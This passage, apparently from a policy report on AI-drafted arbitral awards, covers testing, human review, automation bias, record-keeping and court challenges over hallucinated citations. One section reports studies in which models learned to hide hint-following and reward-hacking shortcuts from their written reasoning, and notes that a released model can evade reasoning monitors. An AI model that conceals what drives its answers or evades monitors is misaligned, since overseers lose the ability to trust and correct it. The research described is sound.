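The tests have to be repeated after each change of model, because even a small update can change who wins, as it did with the Lemon complaints. Retesting takes much less work than the first round because the panel has already worked out the answers. The tester runs the new version on the same 300 files and sends the panel only the cases in which the result changed. A change to the system's instructions or its legal database should trigger the same rerun. Some of the files should be new each time, or the developer will gradually fit the system to the test, perhaps without meaning to.

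### Who should run the tests and what they should publish

Developers have to test their systems while they build them, but they should not choose the cases for the test that the public relies on. An arbitral institution that sells the service has much the same conflict of interest. The independent auditor who reviews the system's instructions and training examples could also select the cases from the institution's files, keep them from the developer and recruit the blind panel. For public courts, *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) proposes a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try out the leading models. Courts could then test the models on sensitive files without giving those files to a vendor.

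Agreement among several AI graders does not prove that an award was right, because they can make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often ten AI graders did so, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between two graders' errors. With a correlation of ρ, *n* graders are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent graders, which here is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. AI graders are useful for picking out awards that a lawyer should read first, but they should not replace the panel or make the final decision on whether an award was right.

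The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* says the AAA started with one narrow type of case because this allowed it to test the system's accuracy, which is a sensible reason. However, the figures it advertises are for savings in cost and time. A shop owner in a dispute over a bad floor would learn more from a page that gave the model version, the test date, the number of cases and who chose them, and how many errors favoured contractors and how many favoured owners. The page should also report the results of reruns and paired tests, and how often the human panel members disagreed with each other. Publishing this information would not reveal a confidential award or a trade secret.

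The auditor should register each test publicly before running it. Otherwise, a company could run ten tests in private and publish only the best result, reporting an excellent score for a mediocre system.

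## Human review, written reasons and records

Testing can measure how often an AI adjudicator drafts a wrong award. The number of wrong awards that reach the parties also depends on who reviews the drafts and whether that person checks them before signing.

### What a reviewer has to do before signing

To review the refit award, the human arbitrator has to compare the draft with the contract, the emails and the photographs themselves. Reading the AI's summary is not enough, because a clause the system missed, such as the one giving the owner 12 months to report defects, will be missing from the summary too.

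The arbitrator also has to look up every authority. A Quebec arbitrator failed to do this, and a court set the award aside. Checking that a case exists and contains the quoted passage is quick, but checking that it supports the point takes longer. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of US public defenders, one lawyer gave the example of asking a legal research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounds reasonable and cites a case, but the case does not support it.

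It also matters whether the human decides before or after seeing the AI's analysis. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in a field he knows well, but only after he has decided the case, according to Minnesota Lawyer (2026). With the AI Arbitrator, the human sees the system's issues and analysis before deciding. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) could reverse this by having the platform withhold the analysis until the arbitrator has read the file and typed a few lines on who should win, how much and why. An arbitrator who had written "contract allows 12 months, deduct $6,000" would almost certainly notice if the AI's draft gave the owner only 14 days.

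The AAA allows five business days for the award, which is enough time for this work if the file is short and the arbitrator is free that week. The fee may be a tighter limit. At $400 an hour, two hours of reading would cost $800, about a third of the $2,500 fee, which also has to cover the AAA's administration.

Pay can also discourage arbitrators from disagreeing with a draft. An arbitrator paid a flat $1,000 per case would earn $500 an hour by approving a draft after two hours, but only about $167 an hour by spending six hours rewriting it. An institution could pay separately for rewriting and promise not to base later appointments on how often an arbitrator changes drafts.

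Reviewers need to know where a system tends to fail. A warning that the system's current version often misses time limits in annexes is much more useful to an arbitrator than general advice to be careful. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, found that the New York courts' rules and guidelines on AI call for evidence that does not exist, such as error rates and lists of tools to avoid, and leave judges to improvise tests.

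The largest experiment on training, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One received JudgeGPT, an assistant that searches Pakistani cases and statutes, with training on how to use it. Another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. The specific training raised use of the tool about fourfold compared with the general course. It also shifted that use towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. Districts with a typical share of specially trained judges resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The fall in appeals is weak evidence of accuracy, because a losing party may not notice an invented authority or may be unable to afford an appeal.

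### Experiments on automation bias

A reviewer can accept an incorrect AI draft (over-reliance) or reject a correct one (under-reliance). *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines good use of AI advice as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. A high rate of agreement with an AI system is therefore little evidence by itself of good use.

An override rate, the share of drafts whose outcome the reviewer changes, does not show how many outcomes the reviewer should have changed. Prison officials in Catalonia use RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether an inmate will reoffend, and disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, though only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites these figures as a sign of excessive compliance. That may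 be right, but the 3.2% covers all inmates and the 18% covers only those rated high-risk, so the two figures do not show how many ratings the officials should have changed.

Agudo and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they knew when the AI was wrong. They gave each of 150 members of the public in Spain three criminal cases with seven witness statements. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, matching the testimony in the first two cases and contradicting it in the third. Half the participants had to confirm or modify the AI's rating before giving their own judgment, which is how such programs usually work in government. The other half judged first. The wrong rating reduced accuracy, particularly among those who saw it before judging, and a preregistered second experiment supported this conclusion.

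The experiment only indirectly supports making arbitrators write down a view before they see the draft. The participants were not lawyers, and each saw a single wrong rating with no reasons attached. A draft award comes with several pages of argument, which may make it harder to reject. In an earlier study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Agudo and colleagues also describe, participants predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then predicted again. They did worse when they saw the algorithm's prediction first or never saw it.

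*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic study, in which AI helped people with legal training review debt cases where the defendant had not responded. The researchers worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles. Before a judge rules for the company that bought the debt, court staff must check more than a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the claim is too old. They have about four minutes per case, and a file averages 55 pages.

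The team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without an AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, in up to ten minutes per case. The assistant recommended an answer on each requirement and highlighted the supporting passages in the original documents. With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, and the time spent fell from about 49 seconds to 37. The table shows how many defective files the students rejected.

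| Defect in the file | Cases with the defect | Rejected without AI | Rejected with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should have prevented judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should have reduced the sum | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Needed a corrected claim | 44 | 86% | 89% |

The clearest gain is in the second row, since the first differs by only one case. The students usually noticed when the assistant was wrong, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without AI got right. Those losses were smaller than the gains from its correct advice.

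The assistant's design may explain part of this result. Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong AI advice, while explanations that let them check the evidence reduced this tendency. An AI-drafted award could link each finding to a highlighted passage in the file. In the refit dispute, the arbitrator would then see the exact words of the handover email. The arbitrator would still have to read the contract, because the system cannot highlight a clause it never found.

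The study also found that human reviewers working without AI can miss defects. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none on the requirements studied, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. The students rejected far more, perhaps because they had a checklist and more time.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, finds that AI decision aids have had a modest effect or none on professional judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions. Those aids mostly give a risk score, which a judge can easily ignore. The finding may not apply to AI systems that draft complete decisions, because a judge who ignores a draft has to write another one.

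Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how arbitrators review AI drafts. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* reports older experiments in which arbitrators, like judges, were prone to anchoring, where the first number a person sees pulls their estimate towards it. A draft that awards $40,000 could therefore raise the award of an arbitrator who would have chosen $34,000 without it. An institution could test this cheaply by giving 100 arbitrators the same closed file, half with a sound draft and half with one containing a planted error.

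### How many errors remain after review

Suppose 5% of an AI adjudicator's drafts contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 60% of those errors, 2% of awards remain wrong (5% × 40%). If they catch only 20%, 4% remain wrong (5% × 80%). Over 1,000 cases, the lower catch rate results in 40 wrong awards instead of 20, with no change in the software.

These sums assume that reviewers never make a sound draft worse. *Putting a human in the loop*, an experiment on non-legal tasks, found that people were more willing to use an algorithm when they could adjust its recommendations, but that their adjustments made the results less accurate. If reviewers also wrongly changed 1% of the 950 sound drafts, they would spoil about 10.

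| Review of 1,000 drafts | Errors missed | Sound drafts made wrong | Wrong awards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewers catch 60% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Reviewers catch 20% | 40 | 10 | 50 |

If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, the parties pay for a review that leaves as many wrong awards as before. Review also helps less as the software improves. If only 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of errors fix 6 drafts but introduce errors into about 10 others, leaving about 14 wrong awards instead of 10. An arbitrator who reviews 20 drafts a year would then see a serious error about once in five years and might stop looking for one. Requiring the arbitrator to name the document or legal rule behind any change to the outcome is a sensible precaution. It should prevent some careless changes without stopping an arbitrator who has found the 12-month clause.

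An institution can estimate what share of errors arbitrators catch by planting errors in drafts for closed cases and sending the drafts to arbitrators as paid exercises. Live cases cannot provide this rate, because nobody records the errors that everyone missed. If arbitrators catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble those found in testing. A single overall rate could hide a serious weakness, because arbitrators can easily catch an invented case by looking it up, but an omitted contract clause is harder to catch.

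### When courts issued unchecked AI errors

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in the summer of 2025 after litigants pointed out mistakes, as ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reported. Both explained the mistakes in letters that October, after Senator Charles Grassley questioned them.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey was handling a securities lawsuit over the company CorMedix. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. On 30 June, chambers issued an early draft that had not gone through its usual review, which includes citation checks. Defence lawyers reported errors in the draft on 22 July.

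Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. The court issued an early draft on 20 July without the final review and replaced it three days later.

According to The Washington Times (2025), both judges had signed the rulings. Neither judge explained in his letter how an unreviewed draft could reach that stage. Both chambers had a review procedure with several steps, but evidently an order could still be issued without them. Software could help by blocking a signature until someone has completed each check.

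Judge Neals put an existing ban on AI drafting and research into writing and said that he had strengthened the review process. Other judges and law professors criticised the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). Their criticism seems fair, since the intern had already broken an unwritten version of the same rule. Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff attach a printout of each cited case. That check works whether a person or an AI wrote the draft. The printouts prove that the cited cases exist, but someone still has to read them.

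In India, two levels of review failed to catch false citations in an insolvency case. In August 2024, a company law tribunal admitted Jammu and Kashmir Bank's insolvency application, which concerned a company's guarantee of another company's loan from the bank. The tribunal cited six precedents. The Supreme Court of India looked up each one in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). Three did not exist. Two were real cases, but the paragraphs quoted from them were invented. The sixth citation misnamed a real case and also quoted an invented paragraph. Checking only that each cited case existed would have missed the invented quotations in at least two of the six.

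The appeal tribunal had listed all six cases in its own judgment and upheld the result without noticing anything wrong with them. The bank said that its lawyers had not cited the cases and that the first tribunal had found them through its own research. The other side therefore had no chance to expose them before the decision.

The Supreme Court set aside both rulings on 2 July 2026 and held that a decision resting on such material "is no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the material had no direct bearing on the result. The bank had to start again nearly two years after winning, although it had done nothing wrong and may well win again because of a clause in the guarantee. A rule this strict gives judges a strong reason to check such material, but it places much of the burden on the innocent winner.

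An earlier Indian case shows the alternative, which is to let the decision stand. A trial court had relied on four non-existent judgments cited by a litigant, according to Shrivastava's *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026). Verdictum's *Supreme Court Takes Note Of Use Of Fake AI-Generated Precedents* reported that the Andhra Pradesh High Court recognised them as AI inventions, issued a caution and upheld the order on its merits. The Supreme Court then took up the matter and declared that basing a decision on such judgments would be misconduct, as Deccan Herald reported that March in *Use of AI generated fake judgments to be treated as misconduct* (2026). The High Court's approach is cheaper and spares the winner a rehearing, but it works only if a judge can separate the invented precedents from the rest of the reasoning.

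In the American cases, opposing lawyers found the errors within weeks and the judges could replace the orders. An arbitrator who discovers an invented authority after signing an AAA award cannot replace the award, because the AAA's rule on corrections does not cover such errors.

### What written reasons do

The UNCITRAL Model Law requires an award to state its reasons unless the parties agree otherwise. If the owner in the refit dispute loses $6,000, the owner can learn from the reasons whether the arbitrator found the floor good enough, treated the email as acceptance, or ruled that the complaint came too late. The owner can then see whether the arbitrator considered the photographs, decide whether a challenge is worth the money, and word emails more carefully after any future refit.

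A court reviewing an award usually cannot correct the arbitrator's legal reasoning, but it still needs to know what the arbitrator decided. If an award gives a contractor $41,200, for example, the written reasons may show that $1,200 of it was for interest nobody claimed. The court could not tell from the total alone whether the arbitrator had gone beyond the dispute.

Written reasons benefit the public mainly when they come from courts, because other people can use them to predict how judges will treat similar disputes. Errors also spread this way. Judge Scott Schlegel told Axios, in *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), that when judges sign an order with something wrong in it, "that's the law". A bad reason in a confidential arbitral award does less damage outside the case.

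Writing reasons can also improve the decision. A judge who tries to justify a result sometimes finds that the argument does not work, and then changes the result. Using a language model removes much of this test, because the model can write a fluent justification for either side, as the models in the persuadability experiment did in all 15 appeals. Deciding first and then asking AI to write the reasons, as Rodriguez sometimes does, protects against anchoring but makes a weak decision easier to defend. The arbitrator can restore part of the test by writing the two or three sentences that the outcome depends on and leaving the background to the AI.

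### Why a model's reasons may not explain its answer

Eric Posner warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. This warning also applies to the intermediate reasoning that many models write before answering. That reasoning can influence the answer, but so can parts of the prompt that don't appear in the explanation.

*Beyond the Black Box*, by Siegel and Turpin, describes a demonstration in which researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is A", and train a model in a setting that rewards it for following the hint even when A is wrong. The model learns to choose A and to argue for it without mentioning the professor. In the refit dispute, a line in the contractor's submission about a famous engineer who approves of such floors might similarly sway a draft whose stated reasons discuss only the email.

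Training can make a model's written reasoning leave out more of what the model did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analysed a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning earning a good score without doing the task as intended, reached the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

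In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions. The run was small and was not used for any released model, so its percentages cannot be used to estimate how often a draft award would conceal something. But an arbitral institution could easily make the same mistake. If it marked down every draft that mentioned a party's reputation, the system might learn to omit reputation from the text while still giving it weight.

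Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Mowshowitz adds that the released model can often evade such monitoring when it has a motive to, though doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Siegel and Turpin describe another approach, training models to admit when a hint has influenced them, and in their tests the trained models almost always did. Both methods make a model's reasoning more useful to an auditor, but neither can guarantee that the reasons given in a particular award are the real ones.

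An auditor can test a stated reason by removing the evidence it depends on. Suppose the contractor wins nine of ten runs on the full file, with the decision each time citing the handover email as the reason. The auditor deletes the email and every reference to it, then runs the file ten more times. If the contractor still wins nine, the email probably made little difference. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a second good argument for the contractor, so the auditor should read the new drafts before drawing a conclusion.

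People also often misreport what influenced them, so an arbitrator's own reasons may not show what led to the decision either. AI-written reasons are still useful as an argument that anyone can check against the contract and the law, but they are poor evidence that the process was fair. An arbitrator who adopts them should be able to defend them from the documents without referring to the draft. Legal Futures' *Arbitrators who use AI warned against "cognitive inertia"* reported that the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline similarly tells arbitrators to take responsibility for both the outcome and the rationale of their decisions.

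### What the case record should contain

If neither the signature nor the reasons prove that a review took place, a party who suspects it did not needs other evidence. The parties to an AAA case agree not to call the arbitrator as a witness, which leaves the record as the main source. For the refit dispute, it could look like this:

| Item | Content | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Every file the system received, with page counts, and all its instructions | Parties, except security instructions |
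| Model | Name, exact version and settings | Parties |
| Sources consulted | Every case, statute or other text the system retrieved, even if the draft does not cite it | Parties |
| Drafts | The issue analysis and each version of the award, with times | Sealed |
| First view | The arbitrator's notes from before seeing the draft | Sealed |
| Human edits | Each change, with a reason if it affects the outcome | Sealed |
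| Time spent | Documents the arbitrator opened, and for how long | Total to the parties, details sealed |

The platform should store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor could then rerun the same version on the same inputs, although one rerun may differ from the original by chance.

The list of sources will not show rules that the model learned in training, which may include the 14-day limit. The platform could flag every legal rule in the draft that matches neither a retrieved source nor a submission. The arbitrator would then have to find an authority for each flagged rule, put the rule to the parties or remove it.

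Records of how long a document was open may not show how long the arbitrator spent reading it. An arbitrator who had a 30-page contract open for forty seconds may have printed it, and one who had it open for an hour may have been away for most of that time. The records are most useful for showing that something never happened, for example that nobody opened or downloaded the photographs.

Such logging is practical, since Mehmood and colleagues used JudgeGPT's chat logs to study what judges asked and how often. But an arbitrator who expects the losing party to read every question may ask fewer of them, including naive questions that would reveal a misunderstanding in time to correct it.

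### Who may see the record

Arbitrators deliberate in private so they can try out and abandon arguments and disagree with one another without pressure from the parties. If the owner could read every draft, the owner would base a challenge on an early version that allowed the $6,000 deduction, even if the arbitrator had a good reason to change it. Arbitrators might then change as little as possible, which would defeat the purpose of review.

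The AI's first draft has a weaker claim to secrecy than the arbitrator's own deliberations, because software does not need confidentiality to deliberate freely. Both parties also agreed to a "preliminary decision" by the system under the AAA's rules. However, anyone with both the first draft and the final award can compare them to see what the arbitrator changed. Sealing the drafts by default therefore seems right, provided a party can have them unsealed for a good reason.

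That reason should be specific. An award that cites a non-existent case would qualify, and so would a time record showing that the arbitrator never opened the contract. A general suspicion that the AI made the decision would not be enough, because every losing party could raise it. An independent person, such as the auditor, could inspect the sealed items first and release only the relevant part. If the owner alleged that nobody had looked at the photographs, the auditor could confirm whether the arbitrator had opened them and keep any notes on the merits sealed.

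Public courts have a stronger reason to keep mistakes visible. Neals and Wingate both removed their faulty orders from public view so nobody would rely on them, while the clerks' offices kept copies. Grassley asked them to restore the originals to preserve a transparent history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Leaving each order on the docket with every page marked "withdrawn" would have met both concerns.

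In a private arbitration, confidentiality limits how widely the institution should share the record and how long it should keep it. In a dispute over a shop refit, for example, the file may contain the shop's sales figures and the contractor's prices. The institution should keep the record on its own systems, bar the developer from training on it without both parties' consent, and remove names before an auditor uses it in a wider study. It should keep the full record for at least the year in which the winner can ask a US court to confirm the award, and longer if a challenge is still pending. After that, it could delete the parties' documents and keep only the model version, the time spent and a note of whether the arbitrator changed the outcome.

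## Court review of awards made with AI

Suppose the arbitrator in the refit dispute signs the AI's draft without noticing its invented 14-day limit for reporting defects. The owner loses $6,000 that the contract's 12-month clause should have protected. American Arbitration Association (AAA) rules do not let the arbitrator correct such an error after the award, so the owner has to go to court and prove one of the few grounds for challenging an award listed in a statute or treaty.

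### Grounds for annulment and the AI complaints that fit them

The main lists of grounds for challenging an award are in section 10 of the US Federal Arbitration Act, Article 34 of the UNCITRAL Model Law (setting awards aside), and Article V of the New York Convention (refusing to enforce them abroad).

| Complaint | US Act, section 10 | Model Law, Article 34(2) | New York Convention, Article V | Example in the refit dispute |
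| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excess of power | (a)(4) | (a)(iii) | (1)(c) | The award includes $1,200 in interest that nobody claimed |
| Departure from the agreed tribunal or procedure | Usually argued under (a)(4) | (a)(iv) | (1)(d) | The human arbitrator signs without reading the file |
| Denial of a hearing | (a)(3) | (a)(ii) | (1)(b) | The system never processes the owner's photographs |
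| Public policy | Not listed | (b)(ii) | (2)(b) | The system treats contractors called Kowalski worse than those called Smith |

Excess of power is a narrower ground in the Model Law and the Convention than in the US Act. Under the first two, it covers awards on matters the parties never submitted, such as interest that no party claimed. A complaint that a machine decided the case falls under a separate ground, that the tribunal did not follow the agreed procedure. The US Act has no such ground, so American lawyers argue that an arbitrator who departs from the contract exceeds their powers.

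The owner may be able to argue that the 14-day error denied it a hearing, because neither side had raised such a limit. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* explains that an English tribunal may breach its duty of fairness if it relies on an invented authority that the parties had no chance to address. The challenger must also show that the tribunal might well have decided differently, which the owner could do by pointing to the 12-month clause. French law offers a similar argument when a tribunal decides a case on material the parties never debated. The owner would find this harder in the United States, where the corresponding ground mainly concerns postponements, evidence the arbitrator refused to hear, and other misbehaviour that prejudiced a party.

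Public policy is the hardest ground to use. Mondaq suggests that it could apply if biased training data led to a discriminatory award. But a test that shows bias across many cases may not prove that bias affected a particular award. In 15 of the 200 pairs in the test described earlier, the contractor won only when named Smith. If the contractor lost 90 of the 200 cases as Kowalski, only about one in six of those losses (15 of 90) would have been wins as Smith. A real Kowalski could not use the test alone to show that the name had probably decided the case.

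### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court became the first court known to have annulled an award over AI, relying on Quebec's version of the agreed-procedure ground. The dispute was between Centre de Santé Osman, which provides accommodation and care for adults, and a Montreal health authority. Osman claimed about 1,225,000 Canadian dollars for the period between signing its contracts and receiving its first resident.

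The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. A national agreement allowed 90 days to submit a written notice of disagreement, and ARIHQ, the association that represents Osman, submitted one in August 2024. The agreement also required the parties to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

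ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award, arguing first that it violated public policy because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the time limits for lawsuits. The usual limit for a breach of contract is three years. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. Even a mistake about a public policy rule does not justify annulment unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. This result did not, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a clause giving a builder 120 days to give notice of a claim.

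Their other argument was that Jeanniot had delegated part of the decision to AI. His legal reasoning relied on five authorities. Nobody could find the first, an article attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand. The next three were court judgments whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the fifth, an arbitral award, did not exist. A labour tribunal decision had a similar number, but its 30-day limit came from the Labour Code, whereas Jeanniot had cited the award to support a limit set by contract.

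Santé Québec, which had absorbed the health authority, argued that the court needed an expert before it could find that Jeanniot had used AI or that the authorities were fictitious. Sheehan disagreed, because a civil claimant has to show only that a fact is more likely than not, and the reference numbers plainly led to other cases. The award's remaining case citations appeared only where Jeanniot summarised the parties' positions. Because every authority behind his own reasoning was fictitious, Sheehan inferred that he had delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

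Santé Québec also pointed out that Quebec's code does not list the use of AI as a ground for annulment. Sheehan accepted this, but the code allows annulment when an arbitrator has not followed the applicable procedure. Parties who choose an arbitrator can expect that person to decide. Sheehan also said that writing reasons helps test the decision, and that deliberations must be kept confidential so that the award reflects the arbitrator's opinion alone. Arbitrators may still use clerks, research assistants and translators if they remain responsible for the reasons.

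A minor breach would not have been enough to annul the award, so Sheehan considered how serious the breach was, whether it undermined the integrity of the process and how far it affected the award. The invented cases were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made Jeanniot reconsider. Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. He added that other awards with wrong references or AI-assisted drafting might stand, for example if the arbitrator had used AI minimally or on a less important issue.

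### How strong the finding of delegation was

Administrative Law Matters treats the case as a basic example of improper delegation, since the parties appointed Jeanniot and not ChatGPT. But according to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, the AI made none of the decisions. The invented citations are strong evidence that nobody checked them, but much weaker evidence about who decided that the notice was late.

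Sheehan could have relied on a narrower finding. The parties were entitled to reasons from their arbitrator, and even on his own account, Jeanniot gave them legal support he had never read, which is a serious breach.

It is also doubtful that the breach changed the result. If Jeanniot had checked his citations, he might have replaced them with the real Court of Appeal decision on the builder's 120-day clause and still dismissed the claim. But another arbitrator had reached a different conclusion on the same issue, so Jeanniot might also have changed his mind. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that some courts applying the New York Convention require proof that the outcome would have been different without the irregularity. ARIHQ might have failed that test.

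European courts have been reluctant to infer that arbitrators delegated their decisions when a human assistant did the drafting. In the Yukos arbitration, Russia alleged that the tribunal's assistant had taken over part of its work. According to Mondaq, the Hague Court of Appeal assumed that the assistant had contributed significantly to the drafting but found no proof that the assistant had helped decide the case. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the arbitrators could choose how much drafting help to use, provided they made the substantive decisions. Courts in France, Germany, England, Switzerland and Belgium have taken a similar view of tribunal secretaries. To challenge an award successfully in those countries, a party would probably need to show more than that AI wrote much of it.

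### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia, a customer of the online game store Steam, claimed that its owner, Valve, had used a monopoly to overcharge him. He sought about $3,267 in damages, which he wanted tripled. The AAA arbitrator Michael Saydah heard the claim together with those of 22 other customers and ruled for Valve in January 2025.

In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer argued that Saydah had combined the cases without LaPaglia's consent, refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and outsourced the decision to AI (Morrow, 2025). The evidence for the last allegation was circumstantial. During a break, Saydah had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about an aviation club. He was also in a hurry to finish before his trip. He issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year, although the hearing transcript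 was 2,000 pages long.

This is weak evidence, since two pages a day is manageable for an experienced arbitrator and many people who use ChatGPT for a club article would not use it to decide a case. The petition's better evidence was that the award contained facts from outside the record. One was that Sony and Microsoft had formed a cloud gaming partnership "just last year", which was badly out of date because the companies announced it in 2019. A language model could have repeated the phrase from old training text, but a person could also have copied it from an old article.

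SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports Valve's reply that people get facts wrong too. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), Valve also told the court that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration counsel for a brief with AI-invented citations. The petition also contained a passage that it attributed to an 1853 Virginia case but that apparently came from an annotation printed with the case.

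The US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction without deciding any of this. Its order, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), explains that the federal antitrust claims in the arbitration did not help LaPaglia because, under the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *Badgerow v. Walters*, the judge could look only at the request to vacate, not at the dispute behind it. LaPaglia also failed to reach the $75,000 threshold, because the award was for zero dollars and he had not estimated the legal fees that he said would exceed that amount.

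Valve had meanwhile asked a Washington state court to confirm the award and reported that the court did so on 30 June 2025. There is no known appeal from the federal dismissal, and as of December 2026 no US court is known to have decided when an arbitrator's use of AI justifies vacating an award.

The petition suggested how a future challenger might avoid having to prove that AI changed the result. It cited *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), in which a federal appeals court vacated an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel and nobody could tell how much influence the impostor had. A court that accepted the comparison might require proof only that AI took part in the decision. But the impostor was a full voting member of the panel, and a court could easily see a drafting tool as more like a clerk.

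### When the parties agreed to an AI draft

ARIHQ and Osman chose a person from a list and did not agree to any AI drafting. If the contractor and the owner opt in to the AI Arbitrator, they agree to a "preliminary decision" by the system, so neither can credibly complain later that AI wrote the first draft.

The same agreement provides for human review. If the arbitrator signs without opening the contract, the owner can complain that the arbitrator skipped an agreed step. That complaint is simpler than the one in Quebec, where the court had to work out from general principles what the parties expected of their arbitrator. An AAA award that rested on five invented authorities would therefore also be vulnerable to challenge, even though both sides had agreed to the use of AI.

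An agreement to let AI decide without human review would weaken that complaint, because nobody would have skipped an agreed check. A court might then treat reliance on a nonexistent case as an ordinary error of law, which it cannot correct. Parties who waive human review may therefore lose their best legal argument against hallucinated authorities. They could still challenge the award on public policy grounds, citing the Indian Supreme Court's view that a decision based on such material is no decision at all. But that case concerned public tribunals, whose authority does not come from the parties' consent.

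A party can still raise some complaints whatever form its consent to the use of AI took. A court cannot treat a party as having accepted an undisclosed tie between the developer and the opposing party. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree to have a case decided on documents, but they cannot agree that one side's documents will go unread. Sheehan also relied on public confidence in arbitration, which private parties cannot waive, so a Quebec court might not accept consent as a complete answer even to the complaint about delegation.

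A party can also lose a good complaint by staying silent. Under section 73 of England's Arbitration Act, a party that continues without objecting generally loses the right to raise the point later, unless it could not have discovered the problem with reasonable diligence. Mayer Brown warns that this rule could bar a party that overlooked an invented case in its opponent's submission, since checking a citation takes only minutes. The rule would not bar a complaint about an invented case that first appeared in the final award. In the AAA's process, the owner should therefore object to any error in the AI's summary when the summary appears, but cannot be expected to object to a draft that the parties never see.

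### Proving AI use in an award without obvious errors

Anyone with access to a legal database could have found the errors in the Quebec award. Jeanniot says he made the decision himself and used AI only for the citations, but the court set aside his award. If an arbitrator let AI decide a case and then had a clerk check every citation, the award would probably stand because it would contain no such evidence of AI use. Invented citations are therefore better evidence of carelessness than of delegating the decision to AI, and they should become rarer as the tools improve. A lawyer quoted by Law360 called the Quebec case "kind of an anomaly" for a similar reason.

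Software designed to detect AI writing is not a good substitute. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-drafted awards and 10% of human ones. If AI secretly drafted 5 of every 100 awards, the detector would correctly flag 4 and wrongly flag 9 or 10, so most flagged awards would be human work. If AI drafted 40 of every 100, the detector would correctly flag 32 and wrongly flag 6. The reliability of a flag therefore depends heavily on how common secret use is, which nobody knows.

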